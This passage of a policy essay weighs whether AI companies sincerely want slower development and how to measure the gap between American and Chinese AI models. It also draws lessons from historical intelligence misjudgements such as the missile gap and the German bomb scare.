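Another possible motive is to shape regulation. Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60- to 90-day waiting period on companies at or near the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that such rules let companies with many lawyers shut out new competitors. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, gives this suspicion some support. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let officials seek to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have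 overridden some state safety rules, whereas Amodei's November essay says states should be free to go further in most areas. By the time the essay appeared, an Anthropic policy lead had promised to change the wording on state law.

The waiting period is harder to explain as a way to burden rivals. It would be hardest on the company that relies most on its latest model for research, and Anthropic says that Claude already leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Anthropic's support for the waiting period is therefore better evidence that it wants restraint than its support for audits, which a rich company can easily afford.

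Companies can also seek political advantage by calling for speed. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that American AI companies had begun to stress the danger of a Chinese lead to win government support and avoid unwanted rules. She also thought Altman and Amodei sincerely believed the winner would take all. If the same companies can benefit from warning about China one year and about moving too fast another, either warning is weak evidence of what they want unless giving it hurts their interests.

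Critics also connect the warnings to Anthropic's sale of shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to go public. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Tech Trenches finds a product launch or financing event close to each of the year's warnings, but there were several of both in 2026, so almost any date would have been close to one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic also repeated the warnings after the sale, which it would have had less reason to do if they had served only to sell shares.

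It remains plausible that an AI company would sincerely slow down if others did, and such a company would act much as Anthropic has. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, describes a company that thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company develops it quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. If the company stops alone, the chance is 60 per cent. If it continues and has an even chance of coming first, the chance is 70 per cent. It should therefore keep going while asking everyone to slow down, since a joint slowdown would be better still if it raised the chance to 90 per cent. But a rival that trusts itself more can make the same calculation, so two companies may race because each fears that the other is more dangerous.

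A company that trusts itself almost completely to build superintelligence safely, however, would see almost no safety benefit in a joint slowdown, so its interests would conflict with its rivals' even if all of them feared the same catastrophe. Another commenter guessed that Amodei puts the risk of doom below 1 per cent if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first under his leadership. Amodei's writing suggests that he is less confident. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, which would make little sense if he thought Anthropic could already hurry safely.

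## Measuring how close the rivals are

A company or government that can't tell what its rival wants can still try to measure what the rival can do. If the rival is ten years behind, the leader can spend a year on safety with little risk, even if the rival is expansionist. If the rival is six months behind, fear of it is reasonable. But neither a small gap nor a huge data centre reveals much about the rival's aims, because a country that only wanted better hospitals might also try to build excellent models.

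### Lag in months

The usual measure is the number of months by which one side's best models trail the other's. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

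A second figure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores and used a generous standard, treating an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of these runs. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

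People often use open models as a proxy for Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, starts with an estimate that open models are three to six months behind and ends with a forecast that Chinese models may fall nine months behind. The proxy introduced little error in spring 2026, because the best open models were Chinese and at least matched China's closed ones. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, against 149.1 for Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. The proxy would be misleading if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, or if an American company released a better open one.

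Estimates also differ in their starting point. Suppose one American model sets a record in January, another beats it in May, and a Chinese model matches the January record in September. The lag is eight months if we count from the January model's release, but four if we count from May, when its record was beaten. Epoch uses the second method in its comparison of open and closed models, while government evaluators usually use the first, comparing release dates.

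A gap in percentage points is even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese AI performance trailed American performance by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. When both sides approach the maximum score, such a gap shrinks even if the follower takes as long as before to reach each level.

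### Leads among American companies

The leading American companies are only weeks apart. Epoch counted 17 changes of leader on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Some of those changes may be noise. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, from three companies, all scored between 156 and 157, and the uncertainty range for each is about ten points wide. The index also tracks models by release date, so a company that holds back a finished model for testing can lose the public lead even if it still has the most capable model.

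Still, the count helps explain why Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since six weeks is most of the time a company typically spends in first place. It also suggests that a company that loses the lead can hope to regain it. Unilateral restraint may therefore be less ruinous than executives fear, unless an intelligence explosion begins before the company catches up.

### Government evaluations

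The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated the models as students and the problems as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves it is

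p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results.

V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the problems on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked as good as American models only two months older. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not see.

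In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that it ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described excitement over the model's apparent ability to match Opus 4.8 as an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was close to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at hacking.

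The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The four-to-seven-month range understates how far behind DeepSeek is, because V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

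AISI had measured a hacking lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had since narrowed. Over a similar period, the average lag Epoch measured for open models grew from three months to four. Both can be true because a developer can catch up at hacking while falling behind at other things. AISI warns against using its results to judge other abilities, and says open models may not repeat the large jump in hacking ability seen in two closed American models in April 2026.

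Neither institute is disinterested. CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and its duties include helping advance American leadership in AI. But AISI used its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks, so American bias is less likely to explain the result.

### Computing power and chips

Because AI models need chips, analysts can also compare the rivals' computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. It also puts Chinese models six and a half months behind American ones, which seems a surprisingly small lag given the difference in computing power.

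The amount of computing used to train a model is an unreliable guide to its quality. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many calculations to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out five months later, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. On the index, GPT-5 scored 150, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and Grok 4 scored 147. Epoch labels its estimates for the two American models speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to erase the difference in computing.

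Companies also use their chips differently than they did two years ago. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that pretraining will fall from 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share for later stages of training will rise from about 5 per cent to 55. An observer who counts only the largest pretraining runs will therefore miss most of the effort.

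Chip counts are also an imperfect measure. Chan told Congress in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000. These figures are plans, and each chip is well behind Nvidia's best. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they repeat steps on older ones, which produces more faulty chips and raises the price of the good ones. Counts of chips in China also leave out those that Chinese companies rent in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has since tightened the rules on such rentals, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

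China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that people who take this as a sign that China will win the AI race are making the common error of mistaking resources for capabilities. She says that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that a data centre with plenty of power still needs advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. However, cheap power does make it easier to run less efficient chips.

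### Spending

The gap in spending is larger than any gap in test scores. By the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had raised their combined investment plans for 2026 to about $725 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* in Tom's Hardware. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on computing for AI will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

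Chinese public money narrows the gap a little. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and a Bank of China plan to provide 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion). Many cities also pay 30 to 60 per cent of companies' costs for renting computing power. But an announced fund may take years to spend, and much of this money will go to ordinary uses of AI.

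Spending shows how much a company or country will bet on AI, but not how much ability it gets for the money. American companies spend partly to serve far more customers. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Chinese developers have also learned to get more from what they spend, for example by building models that use only some of their parts for each word. In AISI's tests, one full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for every attempt with the American one.

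### Military use

An army gains little from an AI model until it has built the model into weapons, planning or intelligence work and trained people to use it. Test scores and chip counts measure none of this, and armed forces keep much of it secret. Analysts therefore rely on published strategies, purchases and parades, and can easily mistake an ambition for an achievement. China's plan for "intelligentised" warfare, for instance, shows what its leaders want their forces to become.

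Hacking tests come closest to measuring something an army could use immediately. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

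The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so we can't infer from these results how the models would do against a well-protected ministry. But they show that a model well behind the leaders can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in. A government worried about attacks on hospitals or water companies should care more about whether a rival has reached that level than about how many months behind it is.

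### How tests mislead

The gap between two models depends heavily on which test an analyst chooses. The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's July report.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 98.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
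| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |

The mathematics test is saturated. Every good model gets nearly everything right, so the test can no longer separate them. PortBench still separates them, and developers have not been able to train on its problems. The hacking puzzles are public and also separate the models clearly, so secrecy isn't the only reason for the wide gaps. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

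Overall rankings can also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American model scored 65. Part of that difference came from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

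The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself does. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. If a Chinese model also scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, an analyst who compared that result with Astra's higher score could report a gap of 37 points between two equally good models.

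Smaller choices about how models are run also affect the measured gap. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. An outside company that hosts an open model badly can make it look weaker than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its set-up to get the best from them.

Secret models are a harder problem because outsiders cannot test them. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system with no score. A Chinese laboratory could also keep a model secret, which would make the true gap smaller than the public one. Disclosure would correct both errors, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can also make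 a close race more dangerous.

### Models trained on a rival's outputs

Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Three American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies had aggressively distilled American models, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny that this explains their progress. Chan thinks it explains only part of it, because Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

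A distilled model's scores on familiar tests may overstate its other abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest exploits despite ranking high overall. That is a guess, since nobody outside Moonshot knows exactly how it trained the model.

Distillation also makes it harder to predict what would happen if American developers slowed down. Amodei warned in September that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace if the Americans slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the shelter of the one in front. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to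 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies so closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar distinction between home-grown abilities and those that depend on American models, chips or secrets. An American pause would reduce only the second kind of progress. How much time it would buy therefore depends on how much China could do alone, which nobody has observed. If ChinaTalk is roughly right, the fear that China would soon overtake a United States that slowed down is exaggerated, though still not baseless, since Chinese developers would keep improving with their own chips and ideas.

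### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 American observers went from underestimating China to overestimating it within days. Many had assumed that Chinese companies could copy but not innovate, or that a shortage of advanced chips would keep them far behind. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, an open model that worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and people began to say that China had caught up.

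Evidence against the first view was already public. The month before, DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which it built R1. Epoch now scores V3 at 133, above the 129 it gives OpenAI's November release of GPT-4o. Observers who judged China by its chip supply had overlooked how much DeepSeek could do with each chip.

The second view relied on comparing R1 with the wrong OpenAI model and misunderstanding a cost figure. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a coding benchmark. By then OpenAI had already announced o3, which it released in April. Epoch scores o3 at 147. The improved version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May still scored lower, at 142. The famous training cost of about $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, and it covered chip rental for the main training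 run but not earlier research and experiments. Comparing it with an American company's whole budget made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

When R1 was released, China might have been more than a year behind the United States, a few months behind, or level. R1 would have been very surprising if China was more than a year behind, and about equally likely in the other two cases. It should have made people drop the first hypothesis without making them think China was more likely to be level than a few months behind. To tell those two apart, they needed private tests against the newest American models, including unreleased ones. Admirers of GLM-5.2 made a milder version of the same mistake after its release in June 2026, when they compared it with Opus 4.8 before CAISI's broader tests were out.

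American Affairs agrees that people overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but puts more emphasis on the risk of complacency. It argues that Americans judge China by American standards, such as the scores of its best models and the size of its data centres, and may overlook cheap, adequate products that win the market. R1 exposed earlier complacency, but the reaction to it also showed how easily one impressive product can persuade people that the whole gap has closed.

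### When models and chips point in different directions

In late 2026, evidence suggested that China was falling further behind in AI models but becoming more self-sufficient in chips. Chinese chipmakers supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of it before 2023. Tighter American restrictions may help explain both trends, since they deprive Chinese developers of good chips now and give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

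In a short race to AGI, the present supply of advanced chips matters most. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a developer will need chips to run thousands of them at once and to test their ideas. A country seven months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power would find it hard to overtake the leader, so the lag in models makes China look closer than it is. A rival could close the gap in models immediately by stealing the leader's model, but it would still have fewer chips to run it on.

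If the race lasts 15 years, the growth of China's chip industry matters more than AI models' test scores this year. Someone who expects AGI to take that long has reason to worry about China's chip production even while Chinese models fall behind, and less reason to think a six-month pause would decide the outcome.

In a contest for customers, a slightly worse model may win if it is cheap and easy to adapt. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face despite scoring lower. American companies that compete mainly with one another have more reason to watch the seven-week turnover at the top of Epoch's index than the seven-month gap to China. A company has little reason to skip a month of testing when its rival is seven months behind, but a strong reason when a rival in the same city may release a better model next week.

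## Checking how a government arrives at its threat assessment

A president deciding whether to race with China will rely on a threat assessment, which is his government's judgement of what a rival can do and intends to do, rather than study benchmark scores or Chinese planning documents himself. Companies and informants supply some of the facts, analysts infer the rival's aims, agencies argue over the wording, and the president compares the result with his own impressions. People can distort the assessment at any of these stages without lying.

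| Stage | Possible distortion | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A source supplies information | The source gains if the government believes it | A company seeking a contract reports a secret Chinese project |
| Analysts infer the rival's aims | They treat what the rival can do as what it wants | China is building a huge cluster of chips, so it must be racing to AGI |
| Analysts fill in what they cannot see | They assume that the rival thinks as they do | An American who expects AGI soon assumes that the Politburo does too |
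| Planners prepare for danger | They plan for the worst case, and readers take it for a forecast | A model that China could train by 2028 becomes one that it will train |
| Agencies agree on a text | Each stresses the threat that its own budget would meet | A cyber agency dwells on hacking and an air force on drones |
| A leader decides | He trusts his own impressions over the report | A president who liked his counterpart dismisses a warning |

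Small errors compound because each stage of an assessment starts from the previous stage's result. Suppose a rival can make 100,000 advanced chips a year. If an informant, an analyst and a planner each add 50 per cent to be safe, the president receives an estimate of almost 340,000.

### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The US government has since declassified its forecasts, so we can compare them with what the Soviets built.

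Howard Stoertz reviewed the episode in a 1968 paper, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The most extreme forecast dates from December 1957, two months after Sputnik, when the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 missiles ready by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single figure for the years ahead, and the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records three. The counts for comparison come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), which is also an intelligence estimate but was written after the launch sites had been located.

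| Date of forecast | Forecast | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | About 4 launchers in mid-1961, besides the test range |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | About 4 launchers in mid-1961, besides the test range |
| August 1960 | By mid-1963, 700 launchers (Air Force), 400 (Director of Central Intelligence) or 200 (Army and Navy) | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |
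| September 1961 | 75–125 launchers by mid-1963, or about 250 (Air Force) | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |

The Americans had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production or deployment. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote in a draft note in February 1961 that the evidence on numbers was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". But the missiles were too important to leave out, and military planners needed figures, so the estimators supplied them.

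American analysts filled the gap partly by asking what they would have done in Moscow's place. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from these years called it crucial whether Soviet leaders thought they could deploy enough missiles by 1961 to impose their will on the United States. After 1961 the Americans would have better-protected missile sites, and the opportunity would pass. Soviet leaders apparently did not plan around that opportunity. They deployed a token force of their first, cumbersome ICBM and waited for a better one. Meanwhile they put far more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed mostly at Europe, and by October 1963 the Americans had found about 675 launch positions for them. The analysts admitted they had difficulty understanding why. An analyst who assumes AGI is the prize may be just as puzzled by a Chinese plan that is largely about factories and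 hospitals.

The Army's intelligence chief objected in 1960 that his colleagues were ignoring evidence. Nobody had positively identified an operational launch site away from the test range, or any troops training to use one. Most of the other agencies considered the direct evidence insufficient to judge the size of the programme, whereas he thought that much of it counted against a large one. Who was right depends on how likely American searches were to find such sites. To use invented figures, suppose a search has a 60 per cent chance of finding a site if the programme is large and a 20 per cent chance if it is small. Finding nothing is then twice as likely with a small programme, and an observer who began at even odds should put the chance of a small one at two in three. If the search covers so little ground that those chances are 6 and 2 per cent, finding nothing barely changes the odds.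 Similarly, anyone who argues that China has no secret AGI project because nobody has seen one needs to say how likely somebody would be to see it if it existed.

The forecasts also matched the services' interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, forecast the most Soviet launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast the fewest. But the Air Force's intelligence chief also had a different view of Soviet aims. He believed Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would never settle for deterrence, and an officer who sincerely believed this would have forecast a large force in any service. The Army and Navy had an interest in a low number, yet their forecast was the most accurate, and even it was too high by two-thirds or more.

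In September 1961, new intelligence, which is still not fully declassified, forced US estimators to cut their figure for the existing Soviet missile force by roughly nine-tenths. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number of launchers that could reach the United States at only 10 to 25. Even that later proved somewhat high, though the Air Force had dissented and said about 50. The estimators still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. This conclusion was defensible, but it shows that their view of Soviet aims had never depended much on how many missiles they thought the Soviets had.

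### The German atomic bomb

During the Second World War, American scientists had strong reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Researchers in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Germans also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after the Allies damaged it, according to HistoryNet. A writer in the New York Review of Books explains that the only use anyone could think of for so much heavy water was to cause a chain reaction in uranium.

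The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and officers, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far the Germans had got towards an atomic bomb. In November 1944 it reached the university at Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a large collection of German papers. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". The Nuclear Museum says the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme like the American one. The Americans had therefore spent about two years trying to finish a bomb before Germany, which had largely stopped trying to build one.

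The inference from heavy water was half right. The Germans did want a chain reaction and were still working on an experimental reactor, but it was wrong to assume that a country doing reactor research was also building a bomb at full speed. Still, with Hitler as the opponent, even a modest chance of a German bomb was a good reason to hurry, and the Americans could not inspect German laboratories until their armies had captured the territory. They deserve credit for sending people to look, since a government can easily leave a fear untested when it justifies what the government is already doing.

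### Threats that were greater than they seemed

The same government soon made the opposite mistake and underestimated a rival. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton notes that the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb, which it tested in August 1949, almost four years sooner than US national security experts had expected. People who remembered the German scare as a false alarm might have wrongly concluded that they could discount the Soviet threat too.

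The agencies later underestimated Soviet missile numbers as well. In October 1963, after learning that their earlier forecasts had been far too high, they predicted that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. By the end of 1969, the Soviets had more than 1,000.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a graver case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments did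 not grasp its size until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them, and that may have made it easier to believe that the Soviets had lost interest too. Assuming that a rival thinks as we do can therefore lead a government to underestimate a threat as well as overestimate it. Like Biopreparat, a secret AI project would have the cover of a respectable civilian purpose, although its chips and electricity use would be harder to hide.

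### What leaders and intelligence services look at

These cases mostly concern the work of analysts, but leaders often judge a rival by other evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence services decide what an opponent wants. She compared three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration's views of the Soviet Union. In an earlier article, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she reports that she drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

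The article tests three explanations. In the first, observers infer an opponent's aims from the size of its forces and whether they are growing. In the second, they judge by acts that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country, leaving an international body or signing an arms control treaty. The article proposes the third, called selective attention, which predicts that leaders will rely on vivid personal experience and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services will rely on what they are best at counting, usually weapons. Mabel González Bustelo, in Global Policy's *Book Review*, notes that the book also tests a fourth explanation, based on military doctrine.

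Yarhi-Milo tested each explanation by checking whether judgements of the opponent's aims changed when the explanation predicted they would, and then whether officials cited the kind of evidence it emphasised. Her own explanation did best. Civilian leaders did not treat the opponent's arms build-up as the main evidence of its long-term aims in any of the three cases, but the intelligence services usually did.

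Leaders gave great weight to personal meetings with their opponents. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues relied on Hitler's private assurances, and Reagan's view of the Soviet Union changed most after repeated, friendly meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Jimmy Carter had personally asked the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at a summit in Vienna to stop intervening in Africa. When the Soviets invaded Afghanistan six months later, Carter felt betrayed, and his opinion of them changed drastically.

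Other officials hardly changed their minds. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as opportunism, not as a sign of a plan to expand. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought the Soviets expansionist after Gorbachev had made major concessions. Even a signal that requires a real sacrifice may therefore not settle an argument about China, because an official who is already convinced can explain it away.

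The intelligence services' method had its own weaknesses. In April 1938 Britain's Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they expected it to avoid war with Britain until then. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet aims to forecast Soviet forces, then cited the forecasts as evidence of those aims. An analyst of AI would make the same mistake by assuming that China wants AGI, projecting an enormous secret cluster of chips from that assumption, and then citing the projected cluster as proof that China wants AGI.

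Yarhi-Milo chose not to ask whether the judgements were correct, so her findings do not show that leaders should defer to their intelligence services. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain but seem to have helped Reagan. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said he had to allow that the president might understand Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met him. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the dictatorships' records are too sparse to study their own judgements. Chinese leaders may judge American aims quite differently.

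### Companies that warn about China

AI companies are sources with a stake in the assessment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that these companies have used the idea of a race with China to win contracts and head off regulation. The spring 2026 article draws on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

Technology companies and their investors have often invoked competition with China when trying to influence US policy. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's proposed safety-testing law would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after attending President Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale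 AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI war". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan and cited China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules on training data.

These examples show that companies used the story and could profit from it, but not that the story is false. The article grants that some of the story's advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an analyst should give it almost no weight as evidence for or against a race. The case against a race has to rest on Chinese plans and conduct, on which Ó hÉigeartaigh and others have substantial evidence.

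It is also unclear how much the companies caused the policy. American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan, not written by the companies, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The toughest American measure, the October 2022 controls on chip exports, hurt Nvidia, which called such controls "misguided". Anthropic has wanted tighter controls. Both companies say they want America to win, but their interests lead them to opposite policies, so an official can't work out which policy is right just by knowing that a company has an interest.

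Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that, according to the article, helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, so the new paper is not independent support for his earlier argument.

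### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Landymore's summary in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When officials pressed him for a source, he answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that he promised proof but never produced it. Officials who looked into the claim found no evidence of such a project, and one told the magazine that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

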